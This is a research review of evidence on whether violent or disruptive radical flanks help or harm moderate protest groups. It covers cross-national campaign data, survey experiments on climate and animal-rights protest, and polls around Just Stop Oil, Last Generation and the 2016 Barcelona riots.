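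Chenoweth and Schock found that 35 of the 58 campaigns without an armed group beside them succeeded, compared with 22 of the 48 that had one. They then ran ten regressions with different controls, such as the country's population and its level of democracy. All ten estimates of an armed flank's effect on the chance of success were negative, ranging from −2 to −20 percentage points, but none was statistically significant.

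A sample this small can fail to show a statistically significant result even when there is a real effect. A simple calculation from the raw counts gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from a success rate about 33 percentage points lower with armed groups to one about 4 points higher. The data are compatible with serious harm from armed groups but hard to reconcile with a large average benefit. Chenoweth and Schock call their results only suggestive.

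The evidence on turnout is clearer. After adjusting for the country's population, campaigns with an armed flank drew about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for campaigns without one. Larger campaigns won more often, and when a regression also controlled for turnout, the estimated harm from an armed flank shrank from about 15 points to 3. Armed groups may therefore harm campaigns by discouraging ordinary people from taking part. But causation could also run the other way, since people in a small, failing campaign have more reason to take up arms.

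Chenoweth and Schock also distinguished armed wings that grew out of the campaign from armed groups separate from it. Campaigns with their own armed wing succeeded in 12 of 29 cases (41 per cent), and those with a separate armed group in 10 of 19 (53 per cent). The difference, if real, matters for founders, who are almost by definition inside their movement. But the evidence is weak because the distinction made no difference once Chenoweth and Schock added controls.

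Tompkins found that campaigns with a radical flank faced more repression and had lower turnout afterwards, so repression may be one way a flank affects a campaign. Campaigns that made no less progress despite this may have gained enough bargaining power or sympathy to make up for the people they lost.

Belgioioso and colleagues report the only positive result, and the benefit they estimate for campaigns with a central leadership is very large. If such a campaign had a 30 per cent chance of major gains in a year without terrorism, the coefficients imply a chance of about 90 per cent in a year with it. An effect that large calls for some caution. Roughly three in ten of the yearly observations had a central leadership and three in ten had terrorism, so if the two were unrelated, only about 30 observations had both, and some of these would be successive years of the same campaign.

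### How the same flank can help and harm

Case studies show why average effects are near zero. In the Philippines, communist guerrillas had been fighting since 1969, and in the 1980s millions of people joined an unarmed movement against the dictator Ferdinand Marcos. Chenoweth and Schock think the guerrillas made the democratic opposition more acceptable to the Filipino middle class and the United States government. But Marcos also used the guerrillas to justify repressing everyone, so the two effects may have cancelled out. The democratic opposition was plainly separate from the communists, and the Catholic Church could support it while criticising them.

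Burma in 1988 also had armed rebels who were independent of the unarmed protesters. But the country was so isolated that no outside power was ready to support the protesters as a moderate alternative, and the army crushed them in the name of national security. A positive flank effect requires an audience that has some influence and is looking for someone else to support.

Moderates in several of these campaigns disavowed violence, with very different results. In South Africa, the African National Congress (ANC) and its allies began a campaign of civil disobedience against the apartheid laws in 1952, and the ANC's membership grew from about 7,000 to 100,000. When riots broke out that October, the organisers condemned them, but the government used them to justify harsher laws against the whole movement. The campaign ended in April 1953.

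In Albania in 1990, crowds protesting against the communist government lynched police officers and attacked public buildings. Belgioioso and colleagues describe how a leader of the new Democratic Party denounced "hooligans and provocateurs" and called for peaceful dialogue. President Ramiz Alia, who was looking for someone to negotiate with, then met the party's leaders and promised multiparty elections. A disavowal gives a government that is willing to make concessions a negotiating partner, but it does little to restrain a government that wants a reason to repress, as South Africa's did.

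### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how each study defines a flank. Chenoweth and Schock count any armed group in the country, including guerrillas in distant provinces with aims of their own. Belgioioso and colleagues count only planned attacks by groups that share the campaign's goals. They also tried NAVCO's broader measure of violent flanks, and a measure of riots, and found no benefit from either, even for hierarchical campaigns. On a broad definition, then, both studies find no general advantage from violence. The dispute is about a narrow set of cases in which a small terrorist group threatens to grow and a strong moderate leadership can stop it.

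The definition of success matters as much. If a government opened talks after a series of bombings and then crushed the campaign two years later, Belgioioso and colleagues would count the year of the talks as a major gain, because they include the start of negotiations. Chenoweth and Schock would record the whole campaign as a failure. Both could be right, since a violent flank might win early concessions and still make final victory less likely.

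Turnout and income are different outcomes again. A moderate group can receive more money from frightened donors while its marches shrink.

Selection affects all of these studies. NAVCO 2.0 includes a campaign only if at least 1,000 people took part. A movement that lost its supporters to fear of violence before it reached that size is missing from the data, which makes violent flanks look less harmful than they are. Belgioioso and colleagues acknowledge that violence may prevent strong moderate organisations from forming at all. They also note that many strong movements stop terrorism before it begins, and these movements are also missing from the comparison.

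The effect of a radical flank may also depend on timing. *Waves of Contention* (Robnett, Glasser and Trammell, 2015) found that under a repressive state, strong ties between moderates and a radical flank brought no benefit before or at the peak of a wave of protest. Without repression, moderates gained by distancing themselves from the radicals after the peak or after the state had made concessions. A study that averages over a whole campaign would miss this. The data in the cross-national studies also end in 2006. According to *Updating Nonviolent Campaigns*, which introduces a later version of NAVCO, nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since 2001, and incidental violence by dissidents has become more common. The two trends may be connected, but governments may also have become better at defeating protest.

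### What would have happened without the radicals

Measuring a flank effect requires knowing how the moderates would have done if the radicals had not existed. No archive contains that information, so researchers have to use substitutes, each of which has a weakness.

The simplest method is to compare a movement with its own past, as Haines did. This can't separate the radicals' effect from that of everything else that changed in the same years, including the tax, legal and philanthropic changes described above. Comparing the movement with others avoids that problem, but radicals do not appear at random. They may appear where the moderates are failing, which makes them look harmful, or where the government is already weak, which makes them look useful. Chenoweth and Schock reply that earlier work found no systematic link between a country's characteristics and whether its dissidents chose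 violence. But that work looked at broad features of countries, which are poor indicators of whether a particular campaign was winning or losing.

Checking the order of events helps a little. Belgioioso and colleagues confirmed that the attacks in their data came before the concessions, and Chenoweth and Schock chose four cases in which low turnout could not have caused the armed struggle. Neither step rules out a common cause. In Albania's case, communist governments elsewhere in Eastern Europe had been falling for a year, which alone could explain both the violence and the concessions.

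Another approach is to look at the reasons officials gave for making concessions. Thailand's prime minister, Thaksin Shinawatra, called new elections in February 2006 after mass protests and a few attacks, and said that "ill-intentioned people" were trying to turn the protests violent. Belgioioso and colleagues cite this in support of their theory, but the evidence is weak because a politician under pressure would much rather claim to be yielding to the danger of violence than to the opposition.

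Comparisons within one country are more promising. Biggs and Andrews used data on 334 cities in the American South to test whether the NAACP, CORE, SCLC and SNCC expanded more in cities that had sit-ins. All the cities had the same federal government, newspapers and foundations, so national trends cannot explain differences between them. But students did not choose the cities at random, and a city with a confident black community may have been more likely to have both a sit-in and a growing NAACP branch. The design also misses national effects, such as a New York donor giving to the national office after reading about a sit-in.

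Despite these problems, the records show that radicals do not always ruin moderates and that moderates can win without radicals. However, the records are not good enough to estimate the size of the effect in a particular movement, let alone predict it.

### From overthrowing governments to passing laws

A group that lobbies for a law differs from a campaign against a dictator in ways that affect almost every result above. Chenoweth and Schock's best evidence of harm concerns turnout, but an organisation that drafts bills and briefs legislators does not depend on crowds. Tompkins's evidence concerns state repression, which such an organisation rarely faces in a democracy. The benefit that Belgioioso and colleagues found depends on a government's fear of civil war. They say maximalist demands are central to their argument because a government has much to lose by meeting them and would not otherwise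 concede.

There is less evidence on ordinary reform movements, and it is no more consistent. The sociologist William Gamson studied a random sample of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. Chenoweth and Schock report that he found less militant groups were no more likely to succeed if more militant ones were pursuing the same interests. *Are You One of Those Women?*, however, describes how moderates in the Texas campaign for an equal rights amendment gained by distancing themselves from the radicals. This is a single case, but it resembles policy advocacy much more closely than a revolution does.

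These cases also differ from a break with founders because the moderate groups came first. The NAACP was founded in 1909 and the Urban League in 1910, half a century before SNCC. The donors in Haines's accounts gave to the movement's older organisations, which were also its respectable ones, so nobody had to break with the founders to look moderate.

South Africa in the 1980s is a closer match. The ANC was by then an old, banned organisation with an armed wing. The United Democratic Front, an unarmed coalition founded in 1983, was organisationally separate from the ANC but drew on its culture of resistance. White students, church groups and foreign supporters backed the unarmed movement in larger numbers than the armed struggle, and Chenoweth and Schock judge that the ANC's violence had a weak positive effect. The Front distanced itself from the ANC's methods but kept its symbols. It could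 do so because the people it wanted to recruit did not consider the ANC disgraced, however extreme it was.

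## Experiments on how people judge moderate groups

Experiments can provide a comparison missing from the archives, a case without the radicals. Researchers give every participant the same description of a moderate protest group and randomly assign them to read that a second group from the same movement is either radical or peaceful. If the two sets of participants rate the moderate group differently by more than chance would explain, the description of the second group caused the difference. This design measures the effect of a second group being radical rather than peaceful, but it does not measure the effect of having a second group at all. The groups are usually invented, and participants read about them only once.

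The studies use different scales, so their results are easier to compare in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers spread. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small and one of 0.5 medium.

### Radical tactics and radical agendas

For their first experiment, Simpson and colleagues recruited 1,116 Americans, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and Independents, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Participants read about an animal rights group. In some versions it wanted better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating, and in others it wanted people to stop using animals altogether. The versions also differed in tactics, with the group either holding marches and teach-ins, or blocking traffic, throwing blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocating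 violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same text about a second group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, which held demonstrations with singing and speeches.

The second experiment, on climate change, had 1,656 participants. Simpson and colleagues preregistered it, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. They varied the demands and tactics of one group. It wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. It either marched peacefully or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The moderate group, Global Warming Warning, lobbied governments, organised petitions and demonstrated peacefully.

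The table gives average support for the moderate group, whose description never changed.

| What participants read about the other group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate agenda | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate tactics, radical agenda | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, moderate agenda | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical tactics, radical agenda | 5.17 | 72.8 |

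Averaged over both agendas, radical tactics raised support for the moderates by about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment, which is a small effect. About 54 per cent of the time, a randomly chosen participant who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more than a randomly chosen participant who had not. Willingness to act for the moderate climate group, for example by signing a petition, rose by a similar amount, from 48.9 to 53.1. The effect did not depend on the participants' political party.

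The radical group's agenda had no reliable effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. In the animal rights experiment, the radical agenda reduced support for the group that held it by 1.93 points, twice as much as its radical tactics did. People disliked the demand to end all use of animals, but they still did not think much better of the group that wanted kinder farms. This is evidence against the simplest objection, that the radical agendas were not radical enough, although in the climate experiment the change of agenda made the group seem only 26 points more radical on a 100-point scale, compared with 46 for the change of tactics. Founders who hold extreme beliefs but act lawfully resemble the group in the table's second row, so these results give little reason to expect that they make anyone else look moderate.

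The contrast that increased support for the moderates was slight, because people already saw them as mild. In the climate experiment, participants' rating of how radical the moderates' tactics were fell from 19 to 15 out of 100. Participants also identified with the moderates more, but Simpson and colleagues measured identification without varying it, so some people may have identified with the group because they already supported it.

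### Support for the protesters and for their cause

Two of the same researchers had earlier reported a seemingly opposite result. In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments, three preregistered. In all six, people supported a movement less if its members used extreme protest, meaning actions that observers see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology website, and the movements included Black Lives Matter, animal rights, and opposition to abortion and to Donald Trump. In an early version of the research, described in Faunalytics' *Extreme And Effective Aren't The Same*, participants read an article or watched a video about a single moderate or extreme protest, then said how much they identified with the movement and supported it.

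Extreme protest actions reduced support even among people who agreed with the protesters. According to a Stanford Graduate School of Business article on the research, conservatives supported the anti-abortion movement less after reading that activists had blocked the entrance to a clinic. Liberals supported anti-Trump protesters less after reading that they had stopped carloads of Trump supporters from reaching a campaign event. The last three experiments examined why support fell. People judged the extreme actions immoral, so they felt less emotional connection to the movement, and then identified with it and supported it less.

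Activists seem not to expect extreme tactics to reduce public support. In a pilot study of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use such tactics, and they thought the tactics would win over the public. In comments quoted in PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020), Feinberg and colleagues suggest that outraged activists may instead protest to express themselves, without calculating the effect on public opinion.

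The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different groups. Feinberg and colleagues asked about the movement whose members blocked the clinic, whereas Simpson and colleagues asked about a separate organisation that had not blocked anything. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues produced both effects in the same participants. Radical tactics reduced support for the animal rights group that used them by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderate group by 0.24. The loss was about four times the gain, so the tactics helped the moderate group but reduced the two groups' combined support.

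The findings conflict on whether radical tactics reduce support for the cause itself. In five of their six experiments, Feinberg and colleagues found that extreme protest also reduced support for the movement's central aim. But Simpson and colleagues found that reading about radical tactics did not make participants less willing to cut back on meat or less favourable to climate policies.

Newer experiments on climate protest have produced conflicting results on the same question. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. They read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade, damage to infrastructure or no protest. The more extreme the protest, the further support fell, both for the group and for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. But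 Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which disruptive protesters lost support but the wider climate movement and its cause did not.

Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, also found no harm to the cause. They gave 1,698 people in Germany one of three versions of a news report about a climate protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. The protesters stood in a park, blocked the street, or blocked the street and were attacked by a driver. Approval of the action was 8.0 on an 11-point scale for the park and 5.9 for the blockade. Approval of the blockade was no higher when a driver attacked the protesters. Support for their demands was the same in all three versions.

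Everyone in Simpson and colleagues' experiments also read about a peaceful group, which may have reminded them that the cause had reasonable supporters. But this may not explain why Simpson and colleagues found no harm, because the German participants read about only one protest and still supported its demands as much as before. However, the German participants may have had firmer opinions. Their sample leaned left and came partly from a university research unit's mailing list, whereas the French sample was representative of the country.

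### Groups with and without a shared past

Dasch and colleagues ran two experiments before Simpson and colleagues had published theirs. Each used three versions of a fictitious newspaper article about two groups. Both groups were peaceful in the first version and violent in the second. In the third, the larger group was peaceful and the smaller one, the radical flank, was violent. Comparing the third version with the first shows how the flank affected the moderates, and comparing it with the second shows how the moderates affected the flank.

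The British study had 485 participants and concerned a university that had cut back on sustainable catering. One group, PlanetVeg, held a peaceful demonstration and emailed staff and students. In the violent-flank version, another group, SuperGreens, harassed people who would not sign its petition and injured a security guard. Support for each group was the average of answers, on a seven-point scale, about joining its protests, giving it money and sharing its posts. Support for PlanetVeg was 4.12 when SuperGreens was violent and 3.36 when it was peaceful, a difference of 0.50 standard deviations. The comparison with PlanetVeg did not significantly reduce support for SuperGreens.

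The American study, which had 455 participants and concerned a campaign to ban fracking in a Utah county, produced nearly the opposite result. The moderates gained 0.16 standard deviations, which could have been chance, while the violent group lost 0.54 compared with its peaceful counterpart. People who cared about the environment supported the moderates significantly more when the other group was violent, and people who did not care showed no change, but the difference between the two audiences was not statistically significant.

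Participants in the American study read an article describing the two groups as a single movement that had split over tactics, while the article in the British study did not mention a shared past. Dasch and colleagues suggest that this difference might explain why the moderates gained less in America. If so, a group that leaves its founders may gain less than a moderate group with no such history.

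The studies' own data give some reason to doubt that a shared past made readers lump the groups together. If it had, the American moderates should have looked more extreme beside violent former colleagues, but readers rated their extremity at 2.26 out of 7 beside a violent group and 2.33 beside a peaceful one. The British moderates, who had no such past, looked slightly more extreme beside a violent group (2.32) than beside a peaceful one (2.08). The studies also differed in country, issue and recruitment website, and any of these could account for the result. A proper test would tell only some readers about the split.

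The British figures also fit poorly with Simpson and colleagues' explanation. Participants supported PlanetVeg more when it appeared beside a violent group, even though they thought PlanetVeg itself a little more extreme, so it cannot have gained support by looking milder. They did identify with it more, by 0.31 standard deviations. Perhaps participants who were sympathetic to the cause wanted a group to support and chose the one that had not hurt anyone. Almost all the British participants were sympathetic, with only about 7 per cent scoring at or below the midpoint of the scale for environmental concern.

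In a further analysis, Dasch and colleagues adjusted for how much each participant supported the other group, and the moderates then gained in both studies. This result is hard to interpret because violence had itself lowered support for the other group. A person who gave the violent group a middling score was probably more enthusiastic about protest in general than one who gave the peaceful group the same score, so comparing the two could exaggerate the moderates' gain.

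Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British study with 127 Americans, using only the peaceful and violent-flank versions. The effect on support for PlanetVeg was essentially zero (0.03 standard deviations). Kane notes that the sample was less female and less conservative than the original, that by chance the group reading the peaceful version had more graduates, and that many participants may not have read carefully. The sample was also small, though large enough to detect the original effect of 0.50. The result is compatible with effects from roughly −0.3 to 0.4, a range that includes the 0.14 that Simpson and colleagues found. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.14 takes about 1,600 people.

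The French experiment was much larger and found no evidence that extreme protest increased support for a more moderate climate group. This result is hard to attribute to a small sample, and it is the strongest evidence against a general positive effect.

### Moderates who denounce or endorse the radicals

In the experiments by Simpson, Dasch and their colleagues, the moderate groups said nothing about the radical ones. *They’re going too far* describes a preregistered experiment in which a moderate group took a position on another group's actions. The 1,407 participants were Austrian adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and region. They read about two climate groups in material adapted from the second experiment by Simpson and colleagues. The first group used either moderate or radical tactics. The second was always moderate, but it either endorsed the first group's actions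 or distanced itself from them.

The moderates gained support from the presence of a radical group only if they distanced themselves from it. The gain was then 0.48 standard deviations, more than three times as large as in the American experiments with silent moderates. Participants also saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more. If the moderates endorsed the radicals, the gain was 0.07, which could have been due to chance.

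In the experiment, endorsing radicals hurt the moderates no more than endorsing another peaceful group, although assimilation should have produced a loss. Distancing helped only when the other group was radical. Moderates who distanced themselves from a peaceful group got no more support than those who endorsed it, and participants thought them less warm. Founders who use ordinary methods are more like the peaceful group. But the peaceful group in the experiment had done nothing wrong, so criticism of it may have looked petty. The experiment did not test criticism of founders who had committed fraud, which might be received very differently.

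The experiment also had no version in which the moderates kept quiet, so it can't show how much of the gap between 0.48 and 0.07 arose because distancing helped the moderates and how much because endorsement hurt them. The earlier experiments offer a rough guide, since most of their estimates for silent moderates lie between those two values.

| Experiment | People compared | What the moderates did | Moderates' gain, in standard deviations |
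|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | Kept silent | 0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | Kept silent | 0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | 319 | Kept silent | 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, United States | 305 | Kept silent after a split | 0.16 (could be chance) |
| Kane | 127 | Kept silent | 0.03 (could be chance) |
| *They’re going too far* | About 700 | Distanced themselves | 0.48 |
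| *They’re going too far* | About 700 | Endorsed the other group | 0.07 (could be chance) |

The average for silent moderates, weighted by the number of people compared, is about 0.17. Including the French experiment would bring it closer to zero. The Austrian study suggests that what moderates say about a radical group may matter more than whether the group exists, but a single study is weak grounds for choosing a strategy.

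### From invented groups to real movements

Participants had no earlier opinion of PlanetVeg or Global Warming Warning, so a few sentences could sway them. Opinions of real groups are harder to change. Joly and colleagues asked their German participants how they felt about two well-known organisations, Last Generation, which glued its members to roads, and Fridays for Future, which began with school strikes. Reading about a blockade did not change their feelings about either group or their likelihood of voting for the main parties. This is weak evidence against a flank effect, positive or negative, because a news report that could not change opinions of Last Generation, the group best known for blockades, was unlikely to change opinions of the more moderate Fridays for Future. Many people had already made up their minds. Of those who read about the protest in the park, 23 per cent later said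 that the activists had blocked a street.

The experiments also make the two groups very easy to tell apart. Each has its own name and paragraph, and participants answer questions to show they understood which group did what. Dasch and colleagues removed people who failed such questions, rushed, or answered carelessly. This is normal practice and improves the data, but it excludes the kind of person who would mix up PlanetVeg and SuperGreens and blame one for the other's violence. The experiments therefore keep *a*, the chance in the earlier formula that an observer lumps the groups together, unusually low. They are better at showing what happens when people distinguish moderates from radicals than how often people do so.

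Opponents would try to raise that chance, but none of these studies includes an opponent. In the climate experiment by Simpson and colleagues, part of the moderates' gain came from participants' belief that other people would approve of the group. Once the researchers accounted for this belief, the remaining direct effect of radical tactics on support was negative. This suggests that some assimilation occurred alongside the contrast, and that opponents could exploit it. However, participants may have assumed that others shared their own opinion, which would distort the calculation.

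An experiment in which participants read one text on one day is a poor imitation of a campaign. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) point out that studies finding harm from disruptive climate protest have mostly used invented groups, while studies of real groups more often find no harm or some benefit. They suggest that experiments measure people's annoyance at a first encounter, which may wear off as they get used to the protesters. Social Change Lab gives a similar warning about its own experiment in *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals*, where disruptive animal rights protest worsened attitudes in the short term. Its other research suggests that this backlash does not last. A gain for moderates could fade just as quickly, but none of the experiments in the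 table followed participants for long enough to find out.

Experiments also give every protest the same audience. In a critique of *Feinberg et al., 2020*, the researcher James Ozden objects that a radical protest usually gets far more coverage than a march, so comparing the effect on each viewer leaves out its main advantage. Equal exposure may also overstate how much moderates benefit from radical protest. Every participant who read about the stone-throwing climate group also read about the moderate group, Global Warming Warning. A newspaper reader may learn about a blockade and never hear of the moderate group it is supposed to help.

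Most of these studies measure what people say they would do rather than what they do. *Do Words Matter* (2026) describes two experiments, with 555 and 1,907 participants, that measured real donations to climate action. Negative media descriptions of moderate activists made their behaviour seem less acceptable, and people who found it less acceptable gave less. This suggests that opinions of activists are somewhat related to donations, but the experiments did not present a moderate group alongside a radical one. It is unknown whether the effects of 0.14 and 0.48 would appear in real donations.

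The experiments and the wider literature also differ on violence. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen found many positive flank effects but judged a negative one more likely when radicals are violent, according to Climate Matters' *Study of the month*. Yet in these experiments, radicals who threw stones and injured a guard helped the moderates. Invented violence has no real victims and leads to no police raids or weeks of angry headlines, so it probably harms moderates less than real violence does. People in different countries may also disagree about what goes too far. The communication researcher Hendrik Meyer suggests that in Germany, where the car is close to sacred, blocking a road may offend people as much as violence does elsewhere.

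The American study by Dasch and colleagues, where the groups had split, and the Austrian study, where the moderates criticized the radicals, come closest to the problem of founders. Neither study made the moderate group dependent on the radical one for money, staff or ideas. The Austrian participants had no reason to suspect that the criticism was insincere, and they might have been less impressed by it if they had read that the radicals funded the moderates.

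## Opinion polls taken before and after real protests

Polls taken around real protests avoid the artificial conditions of the experiments, but researchers cannot control who learns about a protest or what else is in the news that week.

### A week on the M25

From 7 to 11 November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists stopped traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey a nationally representative sample. The first wave, on 4 November, had 1,741 respondents, and 1,415 of them answered again between 14 and 21 November. Ozden and Ostarek (2023), in *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling*, predicted a positive flank effect for Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental organisation. Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden published a paper on the survey in *Nature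 Sustainability* in 2024, but the figures below come from Social Change Lab's earlier report.

Between the two waves, average identification with Friends of the Earth rose from 3.98 to 4.06 points and average support from 4.35 to 4.41. These rises reveal little about Just Stop Oil, because the United Nations climate conference COP27 ran from 6 to 18 November and put climate change in the news anyway. Social Change Lab therefore asked whether Friends of the Earth had gained most among the people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most. It subtracted each person's first answer from their second and fitted a line:

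change in identification = constant + *b* × change in awareness

A person whose awareness rose by one point more than someone else's tended to gain 0.14 points more in identification (the estimate of *b*) and 0.09 points more in support. Either result would rarely occur by chance.

This within-person estimate compares people's answers with their own earlier ones. A single poll could not have separated the effect of awareness from the effects of other traits. People who know about Just Stop Oil probably follow the news and care about the environment, so they would like Friends of the Earth anyway. Subtracting each person's first answer from their second removes the influence of anything about them that stayed the same over the fortnight.

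The effect is small even if the whole association is causal. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, and multiplying that by the association of 0.14 gives a gain in identification of about 0.03 points. That is roughly a third of the observed rise in identification, and the share for support is similar. The 0.14 in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues is measured in standard deviations, so the match is a coincidence. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* describes surveys around real events as giving very small support for a flank effect.

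Friends of the Earth gained goodwill but apparently no practical support. People whose awareness had grown were no more willing to sign its petitions, give it money or attend its events, and their support for climate policies did not grow faster. The questionnaire, *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, used a seven-point scale to measure support for policies, including an end to government licensing of new oil and gas production. The estimate for these policies was slightly negative (−0.05), which could be due to chance.

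### Why the result falls short of a randomised test

How much people heard about Just Stop Oil depended on their own habits, which can change within a fortnight, and not on random assignment. Someone who began to read more news because of COP27 might have learned about Just Stop Oil and also warmed to Friends of the Earth, without the first causing the second. The causation could also be reversed, if people who were warming to environmental groups paid more attention to the motorway protests as a result.

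Social Change Lab replies that a general rise in environmental feeling should also have linked awareness to support for climate policies, and it found no such link. This answers the COP27 objection well, but it is less effective against the possibility that some people became more willing to recognise and approve of any organisation a pollster named. About 60 per cent of respondents claimed to have heard of an organisation that Social Change Lab had made up. If people were guessing, the errors would tend to hide a real effect. But if some were more agreeable in the second poll, their answers about both groups would become more positive together and create a false effect.

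The survey described the two groups to respondents one straight after the other, and Social Change Lab accepts that this could have made the difference between them look starker. Before the week began, 87 per cent of people said they had already heard of Just Stop Oil. The study therefore measures the effect of one more week of publicity, whereas the usual question about a radical flank is what would happen without it.

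Ozden and Ostarek both worked at Social Change Lab, which produces research for protest movements and so has some interest in the result. They registered their analysis in advance, published the data and reported the unwelcome result on climate policies, which makes their findings easier to trust. The organisation was less careful in Big Issue, where it wrote that awareness of a protest "made people more likely" to support Friends of the Earth, a stronger causal claim than the study's design supports.

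The choice of target may matter. In spring 2022 Just Stop Oil had blocked oil depots, with more people and less disruption to the public than in the motorway campaign. Social Change Lab commissioned three polls of about 2,000 people each around the depot protests and found no loss of support for climate policies. Unlike the motorway campaign, these protests coincided with a change in people's willingness to act.

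### Three years of Just Stop Oil

Two weeks is too short to show how a long campaign affects its cause. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity*, published in February 2026, covers the three years up to March 2025, when Just Stop Oil announced an end to its disruptive protests. Public concern about climate change stayed high throughout, but Just Stop Oil was very unpopular, with 16 per cent of the public viewing it favourably.

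In a small survey in July 2023, 83 per cent of 250 respondents had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand, an end to new oil and gas licences, with reasonable accuracy. Newspapers had gradually given activists fewer chances to explain this demand. Most articles about the group in April 2022 quoted an activist, but by June 2023 the proportion had roughly halved. Almost a third of the *Daily Mail*'s print articles about the group contained an insult such as "clowns" or "zealots".

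The Labour Party, then in opposition, also wanted to stop new licences, and Grant Shapps, the Conservative energy secretary, called it the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". This was an attempt to produce assimilation, and the polls moved in the direction he wanted. In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed it, but by July opponents outnumbered supporters. Most of the shift came from people who had voted Conservative in 2019, while Labour and Liberal Democrat voters moved slightly towards a ban. By February 2025 supporters outnumbered opponents again.

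Few people knew what Just Stop Oil was demanding, so the researchers think the government's arguments about energy security and Russia moved opinion. However, voters could dislike a party they associated with the group without knowing the group's demand. The polls cannot separate the two explanations because ministers used both arguments at once.

Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a British study that was partway between a poll and an experiment. Participants read real press articles about disruptive protest, drawn from a set of 100 dominated by Just Stop Oil. The researchers judged the gain in support for policy more important than the harm to people's identity as environmentalists. They suspect that some participants who rejected that identity meant only that they were unlike the activists in the articles.

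### Germany before and after the street blockades

In Germany, the Last Generation (Letzte Generation) began blocking roads in 2022, three years after the Fridays for Future school strikes had become a mass movement. More in Common, which researches social cohesion, has polled Germans on the climate movement as a whole. According to Clean Energy Wire, support fell from 68 per cent in 2021 to 34 per cent in May 2023. The share who thought that climate protests often went too far rose from about half to 85 per cent. Before the 2024 European election, More in Common found that support had partly recovered.

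The fall is far larger than any effect in the experiments, but the two polls were two years apart. In that time Russia invaded Ukraine, energy prices soared and German politicians argued over how people should heat their homes. The question was also about the whole movement, including the Last Generation, so some respondents may have been thinking of the blockades when they answered while still approving of the school strikers, as in the experiment on political scandals.

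A YouGov poll that asked about Fridays for Future by name partly tests whether a milder group benefits from contrast with radical ones. Baltic News' *German appetite for climate protests waning* reports that rejection of the group's frequent protests rose from 49 to 57 per cent in a year. Rejection of more radical actions, such as blockades, rose by only four points, to almost 70 per cent. If contrast had been the main effect, Fridays for Future should have become more popular or at least lost less support. Clean Energy Wire reports that the group publicly criticised the Last Generation's tactics, but the polls do not show whether this reduced its loss of support.

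*Majority of Germans condemn the protest methods of climate activists* (Logan) describes a poll in which 86 per cent of Germans polled said that the radical group Last Generation was damaging the movement's public image. Respondents were judging other people's opinions, though, and may have been wrong.

Two German studies use much shorter periods. Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, used a large household survey conducted throughout the year. Interviewers set their schedules without regard to protests, so whether someone answers just before or just after one is close to random. The study covered 24,535 responses and protests between 2016 and 2020 that reached the main evening television news. In the 14 days after a protest, the share of people who were at all concerned about climate change was 1.2 percentage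 points higher than in the 14 days before.

Brehm and Gruhl found that confrontational protests raised concern about climate change by 1.6 points and marches by 1.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the confrontational protests targeted coal mines and power plants, and the Last Generation did not yet exist. The study also measured concern, not support for any group, so it does not show whether moderate groups gained support. Disruptive groups might well raise concern while making the whole movement less popular.

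Streyczek (2025), in *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support*, applied a similar method to the Last Generation and examined support for the Green Party, a moderate ally. He compared people in places with a protest to people interviewed on the same days in places without one. Support for the Greens was 1.3 percentage points higher after protests, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample contained only 29 protests, and the estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 7.

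Streyczek's more useful finding is that support for the Greens and worry about the environment rose a day or two *before* protests and faded over the following three days. The Last Generation seldom announced its blockades, so advance publicity is an unlikely cause. Streyczek suggests that national news stirred up both opinion and activists in the same cities at the same time. Anyone who simply compares opinion before and after a protest could mistake the effect of such news for the effect of the protest.

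### Riots in Barcelona and in American cities

Violence produced a larger and clearer loss of support. In late May 2016, police evicted squatters from a former bank in Gràcia, a central district of Barcelona, and several days of rioting followed. The squat had links to 15M, or the *indignados*, a previously nonviolent movement that had filled Spanish squares in 2011 to protest against austerity. A face-to-face survey was already under way in the city when the riots began. *'If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd'* (Muñoz and Anduiza, 2019) compared people interviewed before and after that point and estimated that support for 15M fell by 12 percentage points.

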